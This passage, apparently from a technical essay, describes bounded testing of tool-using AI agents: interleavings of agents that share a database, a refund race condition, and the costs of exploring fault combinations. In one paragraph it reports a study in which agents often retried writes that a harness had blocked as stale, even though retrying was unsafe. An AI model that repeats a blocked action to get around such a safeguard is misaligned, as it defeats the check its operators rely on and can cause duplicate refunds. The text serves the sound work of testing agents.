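When agents share a database, the order of their actions also creates branches. Two agents with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. These figures exclude branches created by the models' choices or by tool faults.

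Partial-order reduction helps when the agents' actions don't affect one another, but the interesting failures occur when they do. For example, two refund agents might both see that an order hasn't been refunded before either one refunds it. Here too, a tester can limit the number of unusual events, in this case switches between agents. Only 20 of the 184,756 possible orderings have at most two switches, and those 20 include cases where one agent acts between the other's lookup and refund.

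A harness can block a write if the record has changed since the agent read it, but the agent may then try again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measured how often agents did this in cases where repeating the write was never safe. Agents repeated the write after 48.2% of blocks when the error message reported only that the version had changed and the harness let them read a copy that might be out of date. They repeated it after 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. The wording of error messages is therefore another variable for a search to cover, which multiplies the number of runs again.

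### Where bounded exploration is feasible now

A team can do this today for an agent like the refund agent. The agent has a few tools with structured arguments, its runs rarely exceed 20 calls, the services behind it are simple enough to simulate, and a program can recognize the failure from a ledger. Agents that handle billing, bookings, support tickets or account changes often fit this description. Covering each fault on its own costs between a few dollars and several hundred, and covering every pair of faults costs thousands of dollars with an expensive model. The harness's scripted search costs almost nothing beyond computing time.

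The word "exhaustive" then covers the listed replies, up to a stated number of faults and steps. It covers the model's choices only in the scripted search. Even this limited search is infeasible for browsing agents, long coding projects and groups of agents that share data, except in short stretches around their riskiest actions. Cheaper models will deepen the search only slowly, because a tenfold drop in price adds less than one step to the full 12-way tree. Allowing one more fault in a 20-step run takes about 18 to 29 times as many runs.
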